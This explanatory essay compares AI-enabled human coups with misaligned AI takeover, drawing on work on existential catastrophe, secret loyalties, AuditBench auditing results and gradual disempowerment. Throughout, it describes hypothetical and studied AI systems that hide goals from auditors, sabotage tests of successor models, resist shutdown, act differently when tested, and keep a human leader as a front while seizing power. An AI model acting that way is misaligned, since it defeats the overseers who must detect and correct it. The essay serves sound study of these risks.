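# Which is worse: AI that obeys a few people, or AI that takes power for itself?

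## What are the two outcomes, and is obedient AI in few hands already a catastrophe?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence fear that most of humanity could permanently lose its say over the future. One person or a small group might cause this by using AI systems that follow their orders, or AI systems might take power themselves in pursuit of goals that nobody meant them to have. Which outcome is worse affects what AI companies, governments and safety researchers should try hardest to prevent, because making AI more obedient lowers the risk that it takes power for itself but may raise the risk that its owners use it to take power.

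A country could hand the work of its army, police, courts and ministries to AI systems that obey only its president. Rulers until now have needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse an order to fire on a crowd or get rid of a ballot box. This president wouldn't need those people, and could cancel the next election and have the AI systems enforce the decision for as long as the machines run. In the other outcome, the AI systems are just as capable, but their training went wrong and they obey nobody. They pretend to obey until they no longer have to, then run the country, and in time the world, for their own ends, and the president loses power along with everyone else.

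The president is what the field calls a *principal*, the person or group whose wishes an AI system exists to carry out. A *human takeover* happens when one person or a small group uses obedient AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, whether through a coup, manipulation or slowly accumulating power. A *misaligned AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control in pursuit of goals that no human principal gave them.

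*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) draws much the same distinction between an "AGI takeover catastrophe" and an "AGI misuse catastrophe", where AGI is AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. Both labels include the word "catastrophe", which is premature for the president's case. Whether a human takeover is a catastrophe, as people who work on these risks use the word, depends on how long it lasts and what the ruler does with the world.

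### Aligned with whom?

Much of the confusion here comes from the word "alignment". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained its narrow sense, which concerns only motive. A system is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". An AI that buys its principal apples because it wrongly believes the principal prefers them to oranges is still aligned. Better information would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. An aligned AI can also misjudge a side effect or build a successor that isn't aligned, so a ruler with a loyal AI workforce has no guarantee of keeping one.

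In the same interview, Christiano's stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. He uses "you" in the definition but "humanity" in the example. For many purposes the switch is harmless, because nearly everyone would object to a world of paperclips. But it hides the problem in the president's case, where the president's wishes conflict with humanity's. A workforce that serves the president perfectly is aligned with the president and works against humanity.

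An AI is therefore *aligned to a principal* if it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not those wants are good. An AI aligned to humanity would presumably refuse to cancel the election. An AI aligned with what is actually good might sometimes refuse both the president and the voters, for instance if a majority wanted to mistreat a minority. Some researchers use "alignment" in these broader senses. But if "aligned" means "good for everyone", nobody can state the worry that aligned AI might serve a tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the narrow sense, and they point out that a would-be dictator depends on this kind of alignment, because operators cannot carry out a plan with AI that does not reliably act on their goals. The president's takeover depends on it in the same way.

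### When a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe

The usual standard for the worst outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to permanently and drastically ruin its prospects for developing in a desirable way. An *existential catastrophe*, such as extinction, is therefore an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had.

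Human takeover belongs to a different kind, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord sorts such dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. In the enforced kind, some people want the dystopia and impose it on the rest. A topic page on the EA Forum gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the familiar fictional example. The president's regime would start as an enforced dystopia, but a ruler with very persuasive AI might convince most people to want it, which would be little better.

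One of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe is "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches the limit of technological development, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that the future realises only a small part of its potential value, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. A human takeover has to meet both conditions to belong to this class, and it is easy to describe takeovers that fail one or the other.

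Suppose the president's regime kills millions and collapses after forty years, and the world then recovers. That would be among the worst events in history, but not an existential catastrophe. Or suppose the regime never falls, but the president (or whoever inherits the machines) comes to care about other people and uses nearly all of civilisation's resources to give them excellent lives. The loss might then be modest, even though the takeover is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, says that the value of society under a perfectly stable dictatorship could lie anywhere from "maximally bad" to "maximally good", depending on what the dictator wanted.

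A mild regime is harder to judge. A permanent ruler might keep everyone on Earth safe and comfortable but forbid anyone to settle beyond the solar system. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, this ruler has given up almost all the value the future could have had, because the rest of the galaxy could have held vastly more of them. Someone who thinks a few billion good lives are about as much as one can ask for will see little wrong except the ruler's power. Bostrom accepts that what counts as flawed realization depends partly on values, so people can agree on every fact about the regime and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

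The same tests apply to misaligned AI takeover, which many discussions treat as a catastrophe by definition. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, so the term would include an AI civilisation that replaced us. On his terms, whether the death of every human was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the machines did next. If they had no conscious experience, the future might be rich and technologically advanced with nobody there to enjoy it, and Bostrom uses such a future to illustrate flawed realization. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) adds that even a takeover by AI without feelings need not be a catastrophe, if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. Ord's wording allows the same possibility, since he explains, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis'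 *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, that the focus on humanity is not meant to exclude animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

A catastrophe is also possible even if humans survive. A misaligned AI might keep some humans alive, as we keep giant pandas (a comparison from *Beyond Existential Risk*), and still make the future worth next to nothing. So it is not yet a catastrophe for a few people to have obedient AI. Even if they successfully seize power, that is a catastrophe only if their control lasts and wastes most of the value the future could have had. The same test applies to a takeover by misaligned AI, which may well meet it more often.

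### A scale for the value of the future

Either outcome can be mild or terrible, so a numerical scale is better for comparing them than a yes-or-no label. On this scale, 1 is the best future that humanity could achieve, and 0 is an empty universe, meaning one with nobody in it whose life goes well or badly. Futures worse than that get negative numbers.

The numbers have a definite meaning because they represent choices between gambles, an approach the philosopher William MacAskill takes with Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures* (2025). A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best future and a 70 percent chance of near-term extinction. The best future here means one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Similarly, a future is worth −0.5 if a gamble with a two-thirds chance of that future and a one-third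 chance of the best future would be exactly as good as an empty universe.

The negative part of the scale is easy to leave out, but it matters a great deal for takeovers, since a vindictive ruler might deliberately make the future's value negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such a product can never be negative, although we could easily produce a future with negative value.

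A future with a low score need not be bleak. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility that our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The comfortable regime confined to the solar system could be a nicer place to live than any country today and still score very close to zero for someone who counts every possible life.

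Greaves shows how to get from such numbers back to the word "catastrophe". The event has to cost the future a large fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would cost. Write E[V] for the expected value of the future as things stand and α for the fraction. Then a takeover is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if takeover] > α × (E[V] − E[V if extinction]).

Greaves thinks that 90 percent would be a sensible value for α and that 50 percent would be reasonable too. The choice can determine whether a takeover counts as a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the future is worth 0.4 in expectation without a takeover and 0.05 if the president's regime is permanent, and that the world recovers completely if the regime falls. If the regime has a probability q of being permanent, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future by 0.35q, while extinction would reduce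 it by 0.4. At the 50 percent threshold, the takeover is a catastrophe if q is above about 57 percent. At the 90 percent threshold it never is, because the loss would have to reach 0.36, and even a regime that is certain to last reduces the value by only 0.35.

Using expected value also deals with the problem that nobody can observe permanence. If only takeovers that turn out to be permanent count as catastrophes, people living through one can never be sure that they are in one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, where only the inner circle knows this and everyone else rationally hopes for liberation. If people later discovered the truth, the discovery would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have happened when the regime took power. Greaves reaches this answer by considering what an event would cause and ignoring what it would merely be evidence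 of.

Even with the threshold fixed, the label can mislead decision-makers. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments could form a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but lock in authoritarian rule, lowering the value of the future by 5 percent. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would choose the world government, even though 95 percent of the value for certain is worse than a 99 percent chance of all of it. A human takeover that lowered the value of the future by 40 percent would not qualify for Greaves's label at either threshold, but by the definition of the scale it would be as bad as a 40 percent chance of extinction.

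MacAskill groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction, among the futures of roughly zero value that humanity must avoid to survive. He lists the concentration of power in human hands among the things that would stop a surviving civilisation from flourishing. This is a reasonable first classification, but it assumes most of what is in dispute. A permanent tyranny can be worth nothing or less, and it is an open question whether a future run by misaligned AI would be worth about zero.

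### The views that do the ranking

The scale has no values of its own. Each moral view fills in the numbers differently, and these views do most of the work in the comparison:

- Total utilitarianism holds that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it.
- Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness.
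- A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, usually those alive now or sure to exist.

One close variant of total utilitarianism, the critical-level view, counts only each being's wellbeing above some positive minimum and subtracts any shortfall below it. On this view, a vast population of barely happy beings can make the future worse.

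These views disagree about extinction. Total utilitarians consider it an enormous loss. Greaves notes that it is much less clear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view, and that people who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think it bad at all. But Greaves thinks people who doubt that extinction would be so terrible are still likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. They might reverse the usual ranking and prefer an AI that quietly ended humanity to a human ruler who kept it in misery.

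Some people will object that adding up good and bad lives leaves out the most offensive thing about the president's coup, which is that nobody agreed to it. MacAskill deliberately sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. Others care about continuity. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, with its traditions and its unfinished attempts at a better society. Someone who feels that loyalty could prefer even a bad human ruler to machines that would continue none of that project, although a thorough enough tyrant might end it too.

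### Three ways to distinguish the outcomes

People who ask whether we can distinguish human takeover from misaligned AI takeover may be asking different questions. Some may want to know whether anyone could tell, from the evidence available at the time, which of the two was under way. For example, a citizen who sees AI systems enforcing a decree may not know whether the president is still giving the orders. Others may be asking which outcome is worse, and that question would remain even if everyone knew who was in charge.

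Or they may want to know which one to work against, which also depends on how much a given amount of effort would reduce the chance of each. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a misaligned AI takeover would reduce the value of the future by 0.4 and a human takeover would reduce it by 0.3. If the same effort could cut the chance of the AI takeover by one percentage point or the chance of the human takeover by two, it would gain 0.004 against the AI takeover and 0.006 against the human one. The effort should then go to preventing the human takeover, even though that outcome is less bad.

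## Could anyone tell the two outcomes apart as they happen?

A citizen may be unable to tell who is behind a takeover, because in outline the two kinds go through almost the same three steps:

| Step | Misaligned AI takeover | Coup using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People develop AI that far surpasses humans | People develop AI that far surpasses humans |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and wants power | A small group controls the AI |
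| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the small group |

Whether an AI seizes power for a few people or for itself, it carries out most of the takeover, including making the plans, breaking into computer networks and commanding the robots. The two outcomes differ in the AI's motive, which nobody can see directly, and in who ends up in charge, which may become clear only much later. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines in detail how a few people could use AI to seize power, and much of what it describes would also help a misaligned AI.

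### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers a ruler depends on, and this could happen without secrecy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, and goes ahead despite resignations and a media outcry. In another, the loyalty is closer to an oversight. An army under pressure from a rival power replaces its soldiers with robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never specifies which comes first when the two conflict.

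AI could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI, and orders it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next, without any other human needing to know, until loyal systems reach the army, pass its security tests and later carry out a coup.

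The last risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security or productivity. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if it uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. A group with that much expert labour could design weapons or hack the army's existing robots without hiring anyone who might reveal the plan. It might not need most of the army either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

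All of this would also help a misaligned AI. An army of machines has no soldiers who might refuse an order, whether it comes from the president or from the AI. If only one group has the best AI, nobody outside it has systems good enough to check what that AI is doing. And misalignment could pass from one generation of AI to the next, just as a secret loyalty could. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI influences the training of its successors and sabotages the tests that might have exposed them. An investigator who found the same hidden goal in five generations of a model would still have to work out whether a person or an AI had started it.

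### Whose agenda is it?

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The definition depends on how the model came to behave as it does, and its behaviour may not reveal that.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty to the owner, but xAI said it was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. If xAI was right, Grok had no secret loyalty in the sense just defined, but a model with one might have behaved the same way.

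Someone planning a coup would want their AI to gather money and access, resist shutdown and lie to investigators. A misaligned AI would want to do the same things to carry out its own plans. Catching an AI doing any of them would be good evidence that it had a hidden agenda, but wouldn't help much in determining whether that agenda was its own or a person's.

Even the would-be dictator may not know which outcome is happening. The chief executive in Forethought's example knows what orders the AI received, but not whether it is loyal or only pretending to be. An AI that has learned to hide its goals from every auditor can presumably hide them from the chief executive too.

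*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, points out that a secret loyalty favours a specific principal, such as a person or country, whereas misalignment that emerges by accident need not favour anyone. Auditors could therefore give a model pairs of situations that differ only in whose interests are at stake, and see whether it favours one principal. They could also look for signs of favouritism in its internal workings. But they would have to think of the right principal to test, and a misaligned AI that needed a human front might also favour that person while they were useful.

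The state of alignment research is another clue. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says the threat requires a principal who can train the AI to be loyal. If nobody can reliably give an AI a goal, a hidden agenda is more likely to be the AI's own. By late 2026 the leading companies still had no reliable method, as Pistillo and colleagues stress, and some of the companies' leaders said so. This should shift suspicion slightly from the principal to the AI, though narrow loyalties are already feasible and the balance would change if training methods improved.

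### What auditors can find

To tell whose goal an AI is pursuing, people first have to find the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI auditor can do this. The researchers made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The auditor, another language model, questioned each version at length, then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

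With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best tool, which used a helper model to write many different prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools for inspecting or altering the target's internal workings were less effective, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. For the models that were hardest to audit, even the best tool gave little advantage over conversation alone.

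The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably do better. But it had ten guesses, and it knew there was something to find. It could reliably spot behaviours like flattery that show up in ordinary conversation, but a secret loyalty may appear only in particular situations, so the averages may overstate how easily the auditor would find one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a principal only under specific conditions. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

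Another problem is that more capable models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned.

People had planted all the behaviours in *AuditBench*, so anyone who correctly identified a behaviour also knew its origin. In a real investigation, investigators would still have to find out where the behaviour came from. They would need evidence from outside the model, such as training data, code and records of who ordered what, which is why Forethought recommends auditing training data and code. But AI increasingly produces this evidence. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 90 percent of newly merged code by November 2026. If a chief executive and an AI plotted alone, the AI might have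 written the code, kept the records and helped to run the audit.

### Cases that are partly both

In some cases there is no clear fact about who is in charge, unlike in the cases discussed so far, where there was a fact even if nobody could discover it.

The two outcomes would be hard to tell apart if a ruler had become a figurehead. Suppose a president still signs every decree, but AI advisers supply the information, propose the options, draft the text and carry out the result. Giving the AI an order it would rather not follow might not reveal who is in control, because a patient AI could obey hundreds of unwelcome orders on small matters and use its influence to make sure that the important ones never occur to the president. A president whom the AI has never disobeyed might therefore have full control or none. If the advisers have gradually changed what the president wants, it may not even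 be clear what full control would mean.

AI companies already offer a mild parallel. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover of AI research to AI agents into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decision-making has been handed over least, and senior staff still approve the important decisions. But the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August 2026. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. No one has seized power here, but people could keep the formal authority to decide while losing the knowledge they need to decide well.

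A coup by people can also turn into a takeover by AI. Forethought argues that plotters might use an AI without knowing they had failed to align it, and that their coup might well succeed for a time before the AI took power from them. Plotters would be less likely to rely on an obviously misaligned AI, so one that betrayed them would probably be good at hiding its goals. Ordinary citizens might not notice the second takeover, because the same machines would go on enforcing decrees in the same leader's name.

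*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone seizing power. It argues that governments and economies serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and also, less visibly, because these systems cannot run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that pressure disappears, and votes and spending lose much of their force. States that live on oil revenue show a weaker version of this today, since they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

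Competition would drive the process. Firms and governments that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't, and companies that gained from replacing workers could use their profits to influence the law. An obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, might make things worse in another way, because people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Eventually, politicians might still appear to make the decisions while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and carry them out. People might be rich but powerless or, in a worse version, unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

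In this story, humanity could lose control even if every AI were aligned to its own principal, such as a company or a ministry. An auditor who examined each system might find nothing wrong. The result could count as a misaligned AI takeover if AI systems ended up running the world for purposes that emerged from competition and that no human chose. But if the owners of the AI companies kept control of their systems while everyone else lost influence, the same slow process would end in a human takeover. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with humans in general losing influence, but their mechanism does not guarantee that all humans would lose it equally.

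### Would a successful coup show that the AI is loyal?

In an online discussion of Forethought's study, Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with a critic that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup. A coup would end the race to build AI within the country, though not necessarily between countries. It would also be evidence about the AI, because if systems capable of taking over a country did so on someone's orders and then handed that person the power, it "seems like alignment is working".

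In the same comment, Finnveden argued that attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the whole operation and can hardly ask other people to monitor it, because most of them would oppose the plan. A plotter might also train AI to deceive auditors, rush it into the army without safeguards or follow its advice without understanding it. Attempting a coup can be this dangerous even though a coup that leaves humans in power is evidence that the AI was aligned. But if the AI was aligned, the danger was small to begin with, and Finnveden concluded that AI takeover would probably have been unlikely in such a world even without the coup. This affects how many AI takeovers a human takeover could be said to prevent.

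The evidence depends on the assumption that a misaligned AI would show itself. Another participant asked why an AI that had found humans useful for taking over the United States would stop finding them useful the next day. Such an AI might keep the leader in place while it gathered more power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the coup the AI is equally likely to be loyal or misaligned, and that a loyal AI always leaves the leader in charge. If a misaligned AI would remove the leader immediately in 80 percent of cases, a leader who is still giving orders a month later can be about 83 percent confident that the AI is loyal. If a misaligned AI would instead keep the leader as a front in 90 percent of cases, the same observation raises that confidence only from 50 to about 53 percent. A more capable AI would presumably be better at seeing when a front was useful, so staying in charge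 would tell the leader least about the loyalty of the most dangerous AIs.

A successful coup might also be evidence that the AI is misaligned. Good security and careful audits would make both kinds of takeover harder, so a country where a coup succeeds has probably neglected them. Finnveden largely conceded the point about figureheads and remarked that the disagreement was partly about definitions. If an AI is using a leader who believes he is in charge, and the AI is practically certain to end up in power, the result could be called either a human takeover or an AI takeover.

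If a takeover means lasting control, a real human coup that later gives way to AI control is a stage in an AI takeover. A misaligned AI might also help cause a coup by looking for ambitious people and offering them power in return for access, much as the conquistadors found local allies against the Aztecs. The two outcomes can therefore overlap and cause each other as they happen. They are much easier to tell apart as final states, by asking whose goals would win if the ruler and the AI wanted different things, although a ruler whose wishes the AI has shaped remains a hard case.

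It therefore makes sense to compare a future that a person really controls with one that AI controls, but a coup would not reliably produce the first. Suppose that, on the scale for the value of the future, lasting human rule would be worth 0.3 and misaligned AI rule 0.05. If the leader of a coup has a 60 percent chance of keeping control from the AI, the expected value of the coup is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2, a third less than the value of lasting human rule.

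## Who would have worse values, a person who seizes power or an AI that does?

The figures of 0.3 for lasting human rule and 0.05 for misaligned AI rule are only illustrations, but they assume that a person would do more good with the world than an AI would. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, doubts that. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he says he is "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". When he posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, one reader replied that the same arguments made human takeover look better on balance, though with a lot of uncertainty.

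### Are AIs kinder than people on average?

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI, before either has tried to seize power. People fall well short of their own moral standards. The AI models of early 2025 struck him as humble, patient, honest and kind, and he thinks their training explains this. Selfish and cruel behaviour was often advantageous during human evolution. It still often benefits people within their own lifetimes, because others can't watch them all the time or see what they are thinking. AI developers can monitor a model constantly while they train it. They also put enormous effort into rewarding good behaviour, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common.

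One LessWrong commenter guessed that Claude, Anthropic's model, was probably more altruistic than the median Western person in simple experimental games, but added that the models had nothing at stake. A model that shares money fairly in an experiment could not have spent it anyway. It might behave much more like a person if it faced the same temptations, and an AI in a position to take over the world would have a lot to gain.

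In a more radical reply, one commenter argued that training cannot select for kindness at all in a very capable AI. Such an AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward and gives developers no reason to change the AI. Training would therefore equally reinforce an AI that loves humanity and one that loves paperclips. The commenter concluded that the goals of any AI capable of taking over would be close to random, so learning that one had taken over would hardly change the estimate of its values.

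Other readers argued about whether Claude's kindness was only a role. Someone answered that an AI that plays a kind character in every relevant situation has become kind. That is a fair answer for situations like those the AI has already met. But no AI or person has ever had power over the whole world, so an AI's record so far is a weak guide to what it would do with that much power.

### What seizing power selects for

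Even if Davidson is right about the averages, neither the average AI nor the average person will seize power. He asks readers to picture two bell curves of values, one for people and one for AI systems. The AI curve has a higher average but is much wider. We know roughly what most people want (happiness, games, love, friendship), but a future AI might care about something that seems completely alien to us. If only those at the bad end of each curve seize power, the AIs that do so could have worse values than the people who do.

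Some invented numbers show how this works. Let V be the value of the future that a given ruler would bring about, on the scale where 1 is the best future and 0 is an empty universe. Suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and only those with V below a cutoff c seize power. Their average is then

E[V | V < c] = μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. Let the AI systems have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and set the cutoff at 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.290/0.212, or about 1.367, and the average AI that seizes power has a value of 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.367, or about −0.08. The same steps for people, with two different guesses about how much they vary, give the other rows:

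| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Share below 0.2 | Average of those who seize power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21% | −0.08 |
| People, if they vary little | 0.4 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.10 |
| People, if they vary a lot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34% | −0.13 |

With the narrow human curve, selection reverses the order. The AI systems are better by 0.2 on average, but the ones that take over are worse by about 0.18. With the wide human curve, the order reverses again and the human rulers come out slightly worse. So it isn't enough to know that AI values are more uncertain than human ones. The answer depends on how much more uncertain, and Davidson thinks that people vary massively too. (A normal curve allows some values above 1, which the scale does not, but only the part below 0.2 affects these averages.)

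Davidson then corrects his own account, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their willingness to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. Someone with excellent goals might want power to achieve them. He writes, "All consequentialists want to take over!" Consequentialists are people who judge actions only by their results.

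The nearest equivalent of this restraint in an AI is *corrigibility*, its willingness to be corrected, retrained or shut down by the people responsible for it. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but weaker evidence that training for good values had failed too, especially if corrigibility is hard to instil even in an AI with good values. Some researchers think it is, because an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody can switch it off.

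To put the correction into the calculation, suppose that restraint has to fall below a cutoff, rather than V, and that restraint and values have a correlation of ρ. If the two are jointly normal, the average becomes

E[V | seizes power] = μ − ρσ × φ(z)/Φ(z),

where z is now the cutoff for restraint, in standard deviations from its mean. Keep the shares that seize power at 21 percent of AI systems and 16 percent of people, and use the narrow human curve. At a correlation of 1, nothing changes. At 0.3, the average AI that takes over has a value of 0.39 and the average person 0.31, so the AI is ahead again. It stays ahead for any shared correlation below about 0.53.

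The correlation is probably higher for people, because concern for those a coup would hurt helps stop a decent person from staging one. If it were 1 for people and 0.3 for AI, the figures would be 0.10 and 0.39.

The graph also doesn't show that the human curve describes real variation among billions of people, while the AI curve mostly describes our ignorance about a few systems, each of which might run as millions of copies with the same values. Selection can therefore be much stronger among people. If only one person in a million would seize power, φ(z)/Φ(z) rises to about 4.95, and even a correlation of 0.3 brings the human average down to 0.10, as low as when values alone decided who would seize power.

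Few people will ever get the chance to seize power, and the heads of state and chief executives who might are already not a random sample. Normal curves are also least reliable this far from the mean.

### The people who would do it

Davidson expects the kind of person who seizes power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others). He cites no research for this, and good evidence is hard to get. Dictators rarely take personality tests, so psychologists rely on biographies, speeches and ratings by outside experts. Those experts already know what the dictator did, which makes it hard to use personality to explain those actions. It is also hard to tell whether ruthless people seek power or power makes people ruthless. Keeping ruthless people out of important jobs might help in the first case, but in the second,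 a well-meaning plotter would be dangerous too.

Even a reliable profile of past dictators might not fit the next one. Stalin spent years outmanoeuvring rivals inside a party, and someone squeamish would probably have lost. A chief executive with secretly loyal AI could avoid most of that struggle. This might allow people less brutal than the last century's dictators to seize power, but it would also allow people who were too impulsive or too widely disliked to have succeeded before.

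Davidson offers one reason for optimism about such people. Many of them behave badly to get something, and a ruler with total security and fantastic wealth has less to gain by mistreating anyone. A LessWrong commenter used Hitler to argue the opposite. Hitler protected his inner circle while pursuing genocide, but he also needed other people's cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred, he might have killed nearly everybody. Total power removes some motives for cruelty but also most of the restraints on it, so a greedy ruler might become fairly harmless while a hateful one would become much worse.

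The bell curves are worst at accounting for human hatred. People sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, and Davidson thinks an AI with alien goals would have no reason to. In the narrow human curve, a ruler who creates a future worth −1 is practically impossible, at seven standard deviations below the mean. Suppose instead that 5 percent of the people who seize power would create a future worth −2, and the other 95 percent still average 0.10. The overall average drops to about zero, so even a small chance of a vindictive ruler can cancel out the value expected from all the others.

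Another commenter thought that human malice would at least be local. Power-seeking people can have terrible plans for those around them, but few have strong preferences about other galaxies. Most of the universe might then turn out well, with conditions worse closer to the dictator. Someone replied that a real power-seeker wouldn't leave the other galaxies alone, and would send machines to turn all the matter within reach into reserves for keeping the ruler alive as long as physics allows. That seems more likely of someone who wants to live forever than of someone who mainly wants to be admired. For a total utilitarian, what happens to the other galaxies matters far more than how the dictator treats people on Earth.

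How the ruler got the AI also matters. A company might refuse to use a powerful model because it seems unsafe, but fail to protect the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it. Anyone who took over with a stolen copy would have been able and willing to break into a large company or the US government. The commenter who raised this case expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the people in a position to misuse the AI would be a more ordinary group, but an AI that took over would still be one willing to scheme against its developers.

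### Would an AI make fewer mistakes?

Running the world well takes competence as well as good intentions. Whoever ruled it would have to deal with threats, commitments that nobody could later undo, and perhaps technologies that could wreck civilisation if anyone mishandled them. Davidson thinks AI has a very big advantage in competence, because any AI that managed to seize power would have to be extremely smart, while people do massively stupid things.

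He also concedes that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. A human takeover of the kind at issue requires very capable, obedient AI, so good advice would always be available. But the ruler might ignore it, especially if narcissistic, and an AI trained for perfect loyalty might learn to give only the advice the ruler wanted to hear. Competence would only help an AI with bad goals achieve them more efficiently, so this argument favours AI only for someone who already expects its values to be fairly good.

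A person with an obedient superintelligence would have nearly as much power as the superintelligence. So a similar objection applies to the reply that humans are scarier than AI at any given level of power, but AI is more dangerous overall because biology does not limit its power.

### What automated training does to an AI's character

Davidson's biggest reservation about his own argument is about how developers will train future systems. He based his optimism on models whose character came largely from human feedback. He expected later models to spend far more of their training on tasks such as games, software and AI research, scored by a program. This would reward whatever makes an AI productive, such as making steady progress, using few resources and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with only those drives might use the future for something of almost no value to anyone.

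Davidson still expected some kindness to survive, because developers would go on training for it and automated tasks need not encourage selfishness if the scoring is sound. A software engineering model could also work in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and have its conduct checked from time to time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was less hopeful in the LessWrong discussion. He thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to the old methods with a little human feedback, but he didn't expect them to, and thought training on outcomes would make alignment much harder.

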